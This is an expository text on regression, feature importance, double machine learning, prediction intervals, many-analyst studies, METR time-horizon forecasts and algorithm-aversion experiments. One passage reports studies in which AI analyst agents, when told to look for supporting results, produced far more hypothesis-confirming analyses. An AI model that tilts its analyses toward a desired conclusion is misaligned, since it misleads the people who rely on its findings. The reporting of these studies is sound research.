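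| Season | Price | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Winter | 2 | 90 |
| Winter | 3 | 85 |
| Summer | 4 | 110 |
| Summer | 5 | 105 |

A regression on price alone gives sales = 73 + 7 × price. Adding a term for summer gives sales = 100 − 5 × price + 30 × summer, which fits all four months exactly. Without the summer term, the price coefficient also includes part of the effect of summer. Each extra unit of price goes with a 0.4 higher share of summer months, which raises the coefficient by 0.4 × 30 = 12, from −5 to +7.

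The price-only equation still forecasts tolerably well if the kiosk keeps setting its prices by season. But if the owner raises the winter price from 3 to 4, it forecasts sales of 101, while the equation that includes season forecasts 80.

Leaving a curved effect out of a regression can also give a coefficient the wrong sign. In a hypothetical group of 12 hospital patients, four have a temperature of 35 °C, four 37 °C and four 39 °C. Without treatment, patients at 37 °C stay 5 days and the others stay 8. A drug shortens every stay by one day, and doctors give it to three of the four patients at each abnormal temperature but to only one of the four at 37 °C. A regression on the drug and temperature estimates that the drug lengthens the stay by 0.37 days. A straight line cannot follow the U-shaped effect of temperature, so the drug's coefficient includes part of that effect. Adding the square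 of temperature to the regression gives the correct coefficient of −1.

### Importance measures

A learned model could fit the U shape without an analyst specifying it, but it has no coefficient for the drug. Analysts therefore examine such models by varying the inputs and watching how the forecasts change.

*Permutation importance*, which Breiman introduced for random forests, is the increase in a model's error from shuffling one input's values among the cases. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows that for a linear regression, the average increase in squared error is 2b²v, where b is the input's coefficient and v is the input's variance. Because b is squared, the measure is the same for a drug that shortens hospital stays as for one that lengthens them by the same amount.

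To draw a *partial dependence* curve, the analyst sets one input to the same value in every record, averages the forecasts, and repeats this for other values. For a linear regression, the curve is a straight line with slope b, so it keeps the coefficient's sign. The curve for the kiosk's price-only equation therefore rises by 7 per unit of price, which describes the equation accurately but misstates the effect of a price increase.

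*Shapley values* divide a single forecast among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. The calculation starts from the average forecast and reveals the inputs one at a time. An input's share is the average change in the expected forecast when that input is revealed, taken over all possible orders. SHAP is the best-known software for computing Shapley values.

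The credit each input gets for a forecast depends on what the calculation assumes about the inputs not yet revealed. Suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and its forecast is x₁. Both inputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and both equal 1 in the case at hand. The *marginal* version fills in a hidden input from the whole data set, so x₁ gets a credit of 1 and x₂ gets 0. The *conditional* version fills it in from cases that match the inputs already revealed. Revealing x₂ first then raises the expected forecast from 0 to 0.8, and x₁ adds the remaining 0.2. Revealing x₁ first gives x₁ the full 1 and x₂ nothing. Averaged over the two orders, x₁ gets 0.6 and x₂ gets 0.4, although the model never uses x₂.

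Published examples show the same difference. In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), an input that the model does not use has a conditional importance of 1.28 and a marginal importance of exactly 0. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) uses a linear model with coefficients of 1, 2 and 3. When all three inputs equal 1 and are independent, their credits equal the coefficients. When the last two inputs have a correlation of 0.8, the conditional credits become 1, 2.4 and 2.6.

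Neither version gives the effect of changing x₂. Raising x₂ by one unit raises the outcome by 0.8 if x₂ causes x₁ and x₁ causes the outcome, but it does not change the outcome if x₁ causes x₂ instead. The data, the model and the Shapley values can be identical in both cases, so no calculation on the model can distinguish them. *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning* (Vowels, 2022) simulated nine variables and found that such measures can rate a variable as unimportant even when it is causally critical and highly correlated with the outcome.

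Conditioning on a consequence can even produce a false protective effect. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (2026), both diabetes and eating carbohydrates raise blood glucose. If glucose is high and the patient has eaten few carbohydrates, diabetes becomes the more likely explanation. A model that uses both glucose and carbohydrate intake therefore predicts a lower risk of diabetes when carbohydrate intake is high, and the Shapley values for carbohydrates are negative. A linear regression on the same inputs would have the same problem, so specifying the model's form does not prevent it.

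Applied researchers sometimes overlook that different definitions of the Shapley value give different results when inputs are correlated. *Predicting Low Birth Weight in Big Cities in the United States* calls its SHAP ranking of risk factors "invulnerable to possible multicollinearity", meaning correlation among inputs such as obesity, diabetes and inactivity. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald and Bothmann, 2024) concludes more cautiously that importance measures can provide insight into the process behind the data under certain conditions, and that choosing the right one takes expert knowledge.

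### Simulations with known effects

Hooker and Mentch generated 2,000 observations from a linear equation with ten inputs, five of which had a coefficient of 1. When all the inputs were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for forests, neural networks and linear regression. They then gave two of the five equally strong inputs a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Permutation importance now ranked this pair above the other three for forests and networks, and often above an input with a coefficient of 1.2, while the ranking for linear regression remained correct.

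The cause is extrapolation. Shuffling one of two correlated inputs creates combinations that rarely occur in the data, such as pregnant men when the inputs include sex and pregnancy. A linear regression extends its straight line to such cases, which was correct here because the true equation was linear. A forest forecasts them from distant cases, and the resulting errors inflate the input's measured importance. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing the input and refitting the model, or shuffling the input only among cases with similar values of the other inputs.

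Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, used a measure closer to a coefficient. They raised one input slightly in every case and averaged the change in the forecast per unit of that input. In their simulations with 1,000 observations, x₁ had an effect of 1, x₂ had none, and the two had a correlation of 0.9. Forests misattributed the most effect from x₁ to x₂, followed by penalised linear regression and boosted trees. A forest can use only some of the inputs at each cut, so it often has to use x₂ in place of x₁. A plain neural network was nearly unbiased, but training it with dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units, removed this advantage. Ordinary linear regression was unbiased, as theory guarantees when the true relation is linear.

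Pichler and Hartig also simulated forecasts of lung cancer from smoking, diet and lung volume. Models that used all three inputs were more accurate on new patients from the same population, but models without lung volume were more accurate in a simulated trial that changed how the inputs were related. The researchers had made lung volume a consequence of other variables, and the modeller had to know to leave it out. The trial is an example of the situation Cox raised in his reply to Breiman, in which the cases to predict differ from those on record.

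Correlation between inputs was also the main difficulty in other simulations. In *Explaining Person-by-Item Responses using Person- and Item-Level Predictors via Random Forests*, importance and partial dependence were closer to the true values when the 16 predictors were nearly uncorrelated and the samples were larger. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) describes an estimator of how much each input could improve prediction in the population, with confidence intervals. With 200 inputs, its estimates were closer to the true values than average SHAP values were. It still measures predictive value, not the effect of an intervention.

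### Double machine learning

*Double machine learning* uses learned models to estimate an effect, instead of searching for the effect inside a model trained to forecast. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, start from two equations:

Y = θD + g(X) + e

D = m(X) + v

For the hospital, Y is the length of stay, D is 1 for patients who got the drug and 0 for the others, and X is temperature. The analyst wants θ, the effect of the drug. The functions g and m can have any shape, and e and v are noise that X does not predict. If ℓ(X) = θm(X) + g(X) is the expected stay given temperature alone, subtracting it from the first equation leaves

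Y − ℓ(X) = θ × [D − m(X)] + e

The unknown g has disappeared, and θ is the slope of one set of residuals on the other. In practice the method has four steps:

1. Divide the data at random into two parts.
2. In one part, train any algorithm to predict Y from X, and another to predict D from X.
3. In the other part, subtract these predictions from Y and D, and regress the first residual on the second.
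4. Swap the two parts, repeat, and average the two slopes.

In the hospital example, perfect predictions for a patient with an abnormal temperature are a stay of 7.25 days and a 75% chance of getting the drug. A treated patient stays 7 days, so the residuals are −0.25 for the stay and 0.25 for the drug. An untreated patient stays 8 days, so the residuals are 0.75 and −0.75. If the stay residuals are plotted against the drug residuals, the line through these points has a slope of −1, which exactly matches the one-day shorter stay of treated patients. The patients at 37 °C also fall on this line.

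Real algorithms make errors, partly because they pull their predictions towards the average to reduce variance. A simpler approach would learn only g, subtract it from Y and regress the remainder on D. The table shows each approach's estimate for the 12 patients if every prediction moves part of the way towards the overall average. The true effect is −1.

| Predictions move towards the average by | Learning only g | Double machine learning |
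|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.886 | −0.930 |
| 10% | −0.943 | −0.982 |
| 5% | −0.971 | −0.996 |

Halving the errors halves the bias of the simple approach, but cuts the bias of double machine learning to about a quarter. An error in ℓ does little harm by itself, because the drug residual is unrelated to temperature if m is right. The bias is approximately

average of [(error in ℓ) × (error in m) − θ × (error in m)²] ÷ average of v²

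so it contains only products of errors. If both errors are around 0.1, their product is around 0.01.

The split is necessary because the algorithm can overfit. A tree with a leaf for every patient would have residuals of zero on the patients it was trained on, so θ could not be estimated from them. The algorithm's errors on patients it was not trained on are unrelated to the noise in those patients' data.

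The usual confidence interval is valid only if the bias shrinks faster than the standard error, which falls as n^(−1/2). This holds if the typical errors in ℓ and m each fall faster than n^(−1/4). At n = 10,000, these two rates are 0.01 and 0.1, so the predictions can be much less accurate than the estimate of θ.

Even an error that falls faster than n^(−1/4) can be too much to require. By Stone's result, the typical error in estimating a function of d inputs with k derivatives falls as n^(−k/(2k + d)), which is faster than n^(−1/4) only if d is below 2k. With k = 2, that means at most three inputs. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) confirms that no known method reaches the required rate with many inputs unless the relation has a simplifying structure, such as depending on only a few of them. It adds that the theory often does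 not cover forests and other algorithms at their default settings.

### How double machine learning performs

Chernozhukov and colleagues tested the method in simulations where forests learned the unknown functions. Estimates from the simple approach were far too high, even though g was a smooth function of only a few variables, which should have suited forests. Estimates from double machine learning centred on the true value, and their spread matched the theory. In another simulation, the researchers deliberately used overfitted predictions. The estimates were clearly too low when the sample was not split, and splitting it removed the bias.

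Ahrens and colleagues report a simulation based on 9,915 American households. The target was the average effect of eligibility for a workplace pension plan on a household's financial assets, which was about $6,889. Because eligibility is a yes-or-no treatment, double machine learning combines the two predictions with a different formula, which is equally insensitive to small errors in them.

| Method, all using forests | Bias | Coverage of 95% intervals |
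|---|---|---|
| Double machine learning | $47 | 94.5% |
| Same formula, without splitting the sample | $142 | 91.1% |
| Prediction of assets only, with splitting | $595 | 83.4% |
| Prediction of eligibility only, with splitting | $756 | 85.1% |

The comparison favours forests somewhat, because the researchers also used forests to create the simulated process.

Ahrens and colleagues got less reassuring results from real data. They reanalysed 258,352 tasks on Amazon's MTurk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, to estimate how the reward affects the time until someone takes a task. The inputs included each task's description. With 12 different algorithms, the estimates of θ ranged from −3.9 to 2.1. Both extremes had standard errors above 3 and came from neural networks that predicted the time hardly better than its mean did. Boosted trees predicted far better, with an R² of about 0.85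 for the time and 0.74 for the reward, and gave estimates between −0.04 and −0.06. A weighted combination of all 12 algorithms gave −0.054, which means a 10% higher reward shortens the wait by about 0.5%.

Checking the accuracy of the two predictions on held-out data can therefore reveal an unsuitable algorithm, and Ahrens and colleagues recommend comparing several. But good predictions do not prove that the errors are small enough. In simulations with 1,000 and 3,000 observations, *Analytical and Bootstrap Confidence Intervals of Double Machine Learning* (2026) found that coverage did not necessarily improve with more data, because the intervals narrowed but the bias remained. If the bias equals one standard error, a 95% interval covers the truth 83% of the time. With three times as much data and the same bias, coverage falls to 59%.

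Small samples can also make confidence intervals unreliable. *Double Machine Learning for Panel Data* (2026) reports 400 simulations of 91 banks, about 20 of them treated. Intervals from the standard formula covered the true effect 95.5% of the time when treated and untreated banks were fairly similar, and 89.5% when they were less similar. Coverage in the second case was still only 88.75% when the true functions replaced the learned ones. Too few untreated banks resembled the treated ones, and a better learning algorithm would not fix that.

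Double machine learning also keeps some of the assumptions of regression. The term θD means that the effect is the same for everyone. X must contain every common cause of D and Y, so a kiosk that never recorded the season would still get the wrong sign for the effect of price. Random splitting assumes independent observations. For households followed over several years, Ahrens and colleagues advise keeping all of a household's records in the same part of the split.

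### Intervals for forecasts

A confidence interval for θ measures how precisely the data determine an effect. A prediction interval must cover a single future outcome, so it is usually much wider. It should allow for noise, drift and uncertainty about the model, as well as errors in the inputs, which Januschowski and colleagues list as a further source of uncertainty.

A specified model gives an interval by formula. If a series changes by random, independent and normally distributed steps with standard deviation s, the best forecast is the last value, and the 90% interval h periods ahead is

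last value ± 1.64 × s × √h

With s = 10, this is about ±16 for the next period and ±33 for four periods ahead. The formula needs only enough data to estimate s, and it works for horizons the forecaster has never tested. However, it covers only the noise. It assumes the model form is correct and ignores the uncertainty in s.

Learned models can produce intervals directly, for example by minimising the pinball loss, but no equation guarantees the intervals' coverage. Januschowski and colleagues note that the intervals from machine learning methods in M4 were nevertheless highly accurate.

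*Conformal prediction* builds an interval from the past errors of any model, specified or learned. In its simplest version, the forecaster fits the model on one part of the data and records the size of its errors on another. With 99 such errors and a target of 90%, the interval is the new forecast plus or minus the 90th smallest error. If the new case is like the 99 others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the model's form is wrong or the noise is not normally distributed, although a poor model produces wide intervals.

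The guarantee applies to the average over all cases. Intervals with 90% coverage overall could cover 100% of outcomes for stable products and 80% for erratic ones. To reduce this difference, forecasters can divide each error by an estimate of how variable that product is. They also need at least nine errors to form a 90% interval.

The condition that the new case is like the others is called *exchangeability*, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. Time series often violate it. For example, if the six-point series keeps growing, the regression tree's errors are 3, 5 and 7. Each error is larger than all the earlier ones, so an interval built from the earlier errors never contains the next value.

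The guarantee can fail if only the noise changes. If the noise is normally distributed and its standard deviation rises by half after the forecaster collects the errors, a 90% interval covers only about 73% of outcomes. The formula for a specified model gives the same coverage if s comes from the old data. A specified model can do better if its equation describes how the noise changes, but its coverage then depends on that equation.

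One remedy is to adjust the interval after every outcome. The forecaster starts with an allowed miss rate of 10%, raises it by 0.2 percentage points after each outcome inside the interval, and lowers it by 1.8 points after each miss. A lower allowed rate makes the next interval wider. The adjustments balance when one outcome in ten is a miss, so coverage returns to about 90% in the long run. Coverage can still be far too low just after a change, when a forecaster may need it most. The same correction works for pretrained forecasting models, whose measured coverage varied widely between processes.

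### Choosing the question before fitting

A single linear regression gives a coefficient and a standard error for every input, including inputs nobody asked about. Readers can look these up later, but they need to know what comparison each coefficient represents. In the kiosk's equation, the summer coefficient of 30 is the difference in sales at a fixed price. Observed summer sales were 20 higher, because prices were 2 units higher and each unit of price reduced sales by 5. A reader who asks how much summer adds could want either number.

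With a learned model, the analyst has to decide what to estimate before fitting. *Null importance* (2026) argues more generally that whether an input is "important" depends on the question, the process that generated the data and the algorithm. Double machine learning requires an explicit choice of target. Ahrens and colleagues write that the method is useful only once the researcher has defined the target and understands the assumptions that connect it to the data.

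If the hospital trains a network to forecast length of stay, it cannot later read the drug's effect from that network. It has to go back to the records, decide which inputs were fixed before treatment and could have influenced the doctors' choice, and train new models to predict length of stay and who receives the drug. Estimating a second drug's effect requires another model to predict who receives that drug, and possibly different inputs.

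## Same data, different models, different conclusions

To estimate the second drug's effect, the hospital's analyst has to choose which inputs to include, how to code the outcome and which patients to leave out. A competent colleague with the same records might choose differently and get a different estimate. Many-analyst studies measure how much such estimates vary by giving many teams the same data and question.

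### Human analysts

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 means no difference. If light-skinned players get 4 red cards in 1,000 appearances, the lowest estimate implies 3.6 for dark-skinned players, the median 5.2 and the highest 11.6. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect and nine did not.

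The 29 analyses used 21 different combinations of control variables. The equations show what each team controlled for, but not which team was right. The analysts' prior beliefs and expertise did not readily explain the differences among the analyses.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, attributed the differing results to an imprecise research question. Some teams had looked for bias by referees and others for any difference between the two groups of players, and these questions require different control variables. When Auspurg and Brüderl reanalysed the data using one precise question, the results stayed within a narrow range.

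The second well-known study, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), found even more disagreement. In it, 73 teams used the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, and their estimates ranged from large negative to large positive effects. The organisers recorded each team's decisions, but these explained less than 5% of the variance in the estimates. In the 2021 preprint, 107 decisions together explained at most 2.6% of the variance in the estimates and 10% of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

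This doesn't prove that the differences were random. Suppose each analyst chooses whether to control for national income and whether to include a time trend. The estimate is +1 if the analyst does both or neither, and −1 if the analyst does only one. The two choices together determine the result completely, but neither explains any of the variance by itself. No two models in the study were identical, and 73 teams are too few to measure the effects of most combinations of 107 decisions.

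### AI systems as the analysts

AI agents can now repeat such studies cheaply. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents, all running Anthropic's Claude models, test six hypotheses on ten years of trading data for one US share fund. Here, single choices explained much of the disagreement. The middle half of the estimates of annual growth in trading volume spanned 10.69 percentage points. Whether agents counted volume in dollars or in shares accounted for 95% of the variance. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points.

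The dollar value of trading can grow while the number of shares traded falls, so the two measure different things. This supports Auspurg and Brüderl's view that analysts often disagree because they are answering different questions. Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread of the agents' estimates. The spread narrowed substantially only after the agents saw the five top-rated reports, a change Gao and Xiao attribute mostly to imitation.

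They then had agents list the defensible choices behind ten published studies and run 1,755 alternative analyses. The agents reproduced every original estimate. But a paper's main conclusion kept its sign and stayed statistically significant in anywhere from 0% to 78% of the valid alternatives, with two papers at 0%. These percentages depend on which analyses the agents rated as valid and which significance test they chose, so they are not the probability that a paper is right.

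Stating the question precisely does not always remove the disagreement. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) told their AI agents exactly what to estimate in each of three datasets, including the red-card data. A separate AI auditor accepted 3,303 of the 4,946 analyses. On a question about television news and political views, even the accepted estimates ranged from negative to positive.

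Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions. Describing a hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when agents were encouraged to search for supporting results than when they were told the hypothesis was implausible. The auditor rejected many of the worst cases, but the effect remained. A reader who sees only the final equation cannot tell how many others were tried first.

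*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports more reassuring results about estimates. In 20 runs on the immigration question, the agents' estimates stayed close to the human consensus. Telling the agents to adopt an anti-immigration view changed their methods but not their average estimates or final verdicts. According to the study, the main risk of bias lies in the step from estimates to a verdict.

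### The Rashomon effect

Breiman pointed out in 2001 that two statisticians can each fit a model to the same data, pass all the standard checks, and still reach different conclusions about how the data arose. More generally, many different models often have almost the same error. He called this the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

Breiman's example was a linear regression that may use any five of 30 available inputs. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman printed three such equations. The only input that appeared in more than one was input 8, with a coefficient of −0.6 in the first equation and −13.2 in the third. Each equation is easy to read, but together they don't show clearly which inputs matter.

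Learned models have the same problem. Breiman found that removing a random 2–3% of the data could produce a very different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

Correlated inputs are a common reason that models fitted to the same data support different conclusions. Suppose y = x₁ + noise, where the noise and both inputs have a variance of 1, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.99 with x₁ but no effect of its own. The best forecast from x₁ has an expected squared error of 1, compared with about 1.02 for the best forecast from x₂. While the correlation lasted, a forecaster would hardly notice having used the wrong input, since it would take roughly 800 test cases for the difference to reach two standard errors. But if a new policy raised x₁ by one unit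 and left x₂ alone, the model using x₁ would forecast a one-unit rise in y, while the model using x₂ would forecast no change.

### Equal on the test data, different elsewhere

D'Amour and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of this kind of change in conditions in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. These models may behave differently under new conditions, and the forecaster gets one of them more or less by chance.

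In one experiment, researchers trained 50 image-recognition networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images. The networks had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied far more on images that had been pixelated or otherwise altered. Networks that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina showed a similar pattern when the photographs came from a type of camera missing from the training data. Choosing the network with the best ordinary test score would not have solved the problem, because those scores hardly differed.

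D'Amour and colleagues also used a simple epidemic model to show that a specified model can be underspecified. If β is the rate of transmission and γ the share of infectious people who recover each day, the number of infectious people at first grows at a rate of β − γ. Growth of 10% a day fits both β = 0.2 with γ = 0.1 and β = 0.6 with γ = 0.5. The two versions are nearly indistinguishable in the early data, but if behaviour doesn't change, the first predicts that about 80% of the population will eventually be infected and the second about 31%. Measuring how long patients stay infectious would tell the two versions apart much sooner than waiting for more case counts.

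Miller and colleagues suggest that scientific theory can help with the Rashomon effect by ruling out some of the equally accurate models, as their glucose simulator does. However, someone still has to decide which parts of the theory to build in.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin drew a more hopeful conclusion from the Rashomon effect. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that if many different models are about equally accurate, at least one of them is often simple enough to read, so a forecaster should look for that model before accepting a black box. She prefers this to explaining a black box afterwards, because an explanation that matched the black box in every case would itself be the model.

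Her best-known example is a short list of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose questionnaire has 137 questions.

By this argument, a simple, accurate model is likely but not guaranteed, because a large set of accurate models could consist entirely of complicated ones. New arrests are also hard to predict with any method, and bias-variance theory implies that noisy outcomes favour simple models. The example is therefore weak evidence about problems where complicated patterns predict well. Rudin's claim is strongest for tables whose columns have a clear meaning and weakest for images and sound, where a single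 pixel or moment means little alone.

Finding the simple model can also take a lot of computation, because the number of possible rule lists grows very quickly with the number of inputs. Rudin acknowledged this and saw it as a reason to develop better search methods. Boosted trees clearly beat logistic regression on a few of Silvey and Liu's clinical datasets. This does not refute Rudin, since a regression with curves or a short rule list might have closed the gap, though finding that model would have taken more work.

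A readable model can also be mistaken for an explanation of the world. All three of Breiman's equations were readable, and at most one could have been the true relation. A rule list shows exactly how a forecast was made, so a defendant can check whether the court used the right age and number of offences. But an equally accurate list might use employment instead of age, and neither list would show what causes crime.

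### Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI systems can complete

Sometimes there are too few observations to learn a form at all, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the one the forecaster specifies. One prominent case is the work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It gives each system a set of mostly software tasks and estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. For each system, it then fits the curve

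log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

The *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. With a = 3, b = 0.6 and time in minutes, it is 2⁵, or 32 minutes. The same system's 80% horizon is only about 6 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the AI system works on it.

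The second step plots each AI system's horizon against its release date. The original 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, METR updated the chart and added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

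Suppose the horizon is 40 hours today. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 125 working years (250,000 hours) in about 45 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, it will reach that level in about 26 months, and the formula gives an infinite horizon after 36 months. Yet one year from now, the two curves predict about 400 and 580 hours, respectively. In January 2026, METR (2026) described its error bars as about a factor of two in each direction, so another year of data might not show which curve is right.

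*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis from early 2026, tested this on the actual results. Four growth curves fitted the data about equally well but gave very different average dates for reaching a 50% chance of success:

| Assumed growth | Month-long tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law, here faster than exponential | January 2028 | June 2030 |
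| Quadratic on the log scale, faster than exponential | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

In the reanalysis, the analyst also fitted a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The data barely changed the estimate of that date from what the analyst had assumed beforehand.

METR chose an exponential because it fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which is a faster-than-exponential curve. Growth has sped up since then, but either a faster-than-exponential curve or a single change of pace around 2024 could explain the shorter doubling time. The curve predicts that the doubling time will keep shrinking, while a single change implies that the new pace will continue.

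One exponential forecast has already proved too low. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, allowed for some acceleration and predicted 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. By November the horizon had reached roughly 40 hours, although the new tasks make the comparison inexact. Her curve had the form METR recommends, and the error came mainly from its growth rate.

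Analysts also disagree about the points on the chart. For one leading AI system of late 2025, METR calculated an 80% horizon of 42 minutes, while the reanalysis got about 5 minutes. A statistician who works with METR built a third model, which gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems. He thought his results differed from the reanalysis partly because of tasks that no person had completed under timed conditions, for which METR uses estimates of human time. In January 2026, METR's suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them (METR, 2026).

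The growth rate is less sensitive to such choices. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves, though, by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, in which case their shorter times would make recent progress look slower than it was.

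The shape of the curve also depends on the choice of scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the straight line in METR's equation with a flexible curve shared by 26 AI systems. They found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for these systems than 2-minute tasks. A small improvement can therefore raise a system's horizon from 2 minutes to 30 minutes, while the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that, without a scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, nobody can establish whether AI capability grows exponentially.

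Software tasks with checkable answers may also be a poor guide to other work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates on METR's scale with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times the time horizon at OpenAI and 41 times the time horizon at Google. METR's November update included a test in which AI systems designed new evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

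The data cannot determine the shape of the curve, so forecasters choose it mostly based on their view of what drives progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI systems already speed up the research that produces their successors. If that effect compounds, growth will be faster than exponential. To test this, researchers would need to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, and whether that speed-up grows with each new generation of systems.

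## Experiments on whether people trust and use model forecasts

Supporters of readable models, such as Rudin's rule list, hope that people will follow the models' forecasts when they are right and overrule them when they are wrong. Experiments can test this only if they distinguish *trust*, which means relying on a model, from *warranted trust*, which means relying on it when its forecast is better than the one the person would otherwise use.

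How often people follow a model's forecasts doesn't show whether their trust in it is warranted. Suppose a model forecasts better than its user in 90 of 100 cases, and the user overrules it in ten. If those are exactly the ten cases where the user forecasts better, the user gets the better forecast every time. If they are picked at random, the user gets the better forecast in only about 82 cases, fewer than the 90 from always following the model.

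### After people see a model err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with about 2,400 participants. In the first, participants used application data, such as test scores and work experience, to forecast MBA students' performance as a percentile of their class. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same kind of data. Before the paid round, some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results, some saw how 15 of their own forecasts had turned out, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

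In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results chose it less often. The model was nevertheless more accurate than the participants, whose errors were 15–29% larger in the task involving students and 90–97% larger in a task that involved ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Of the 741 people who saw both their own results and the model's, 83% saw the model do better. In three of the four studies, even those who saw the model do better chose it significantly less often than people who had not seen its results.

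Dietvorst and colleagues called this *algorithm aversion*, using "algorithm" for any evidence-based forecasting formula, so the term covers both specified and learned models. Part of the loss of confidence was reasonable. In the largest study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got 6 right. But people who had seen both the model's results and their own overestimated the model's average error, putting it at 6.5 ranks when it was about 4.4. They estimated their own error accurately, at 8.3 ranks, and on average still rated the model as more accurate.

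The size of the effect depended on what people believed about the model. Among participants in that study who thought the model was more likely than they were to get exact answers, 63% chose it if they had not seen its results and 55% if they had. Seeing that their own errors were larger than the model's did not consistently lower participants' confidence in themselves. They also thought that people were better than models at learning from mistakes, which is reasonable if the model is not refitted.

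### Letting people adjust the forecast

In a follow-up, Dietvorst and colleagues' *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, participants forecast high school students' percentiles on a maths test from nine facts about each student. They learned that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then chose whether to use the model or their own forecasts. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. A later experiment with 816 people tested tighter limits on adjustments in the same task.

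| Largest change allowed | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | none |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

The last three shares do not differ significantly, so being allowed to change the forecast mattered more than how far people could change it. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists a desire for agency among the causes of aversion. The table fits that explanation, since an adjustment of 2 percentiles gives people some control but hardly affects the result.

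A tight limit also protects accuracy, because with a limit of 2 nobody can make a forecast worse by more than 2 percentiles. Looser rules can increase trust in the model without improving the forecasts. On the airline task, 77% of people chose the model when they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts by any amount, against 47% when they could change nothing. Yet the two groups' final forecasts were about equally accurate, because some of those who used the model changed its forecasts considerably, and those who declined it forecast especially badly.

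### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Their participants made an estimate, received advice, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers measured

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

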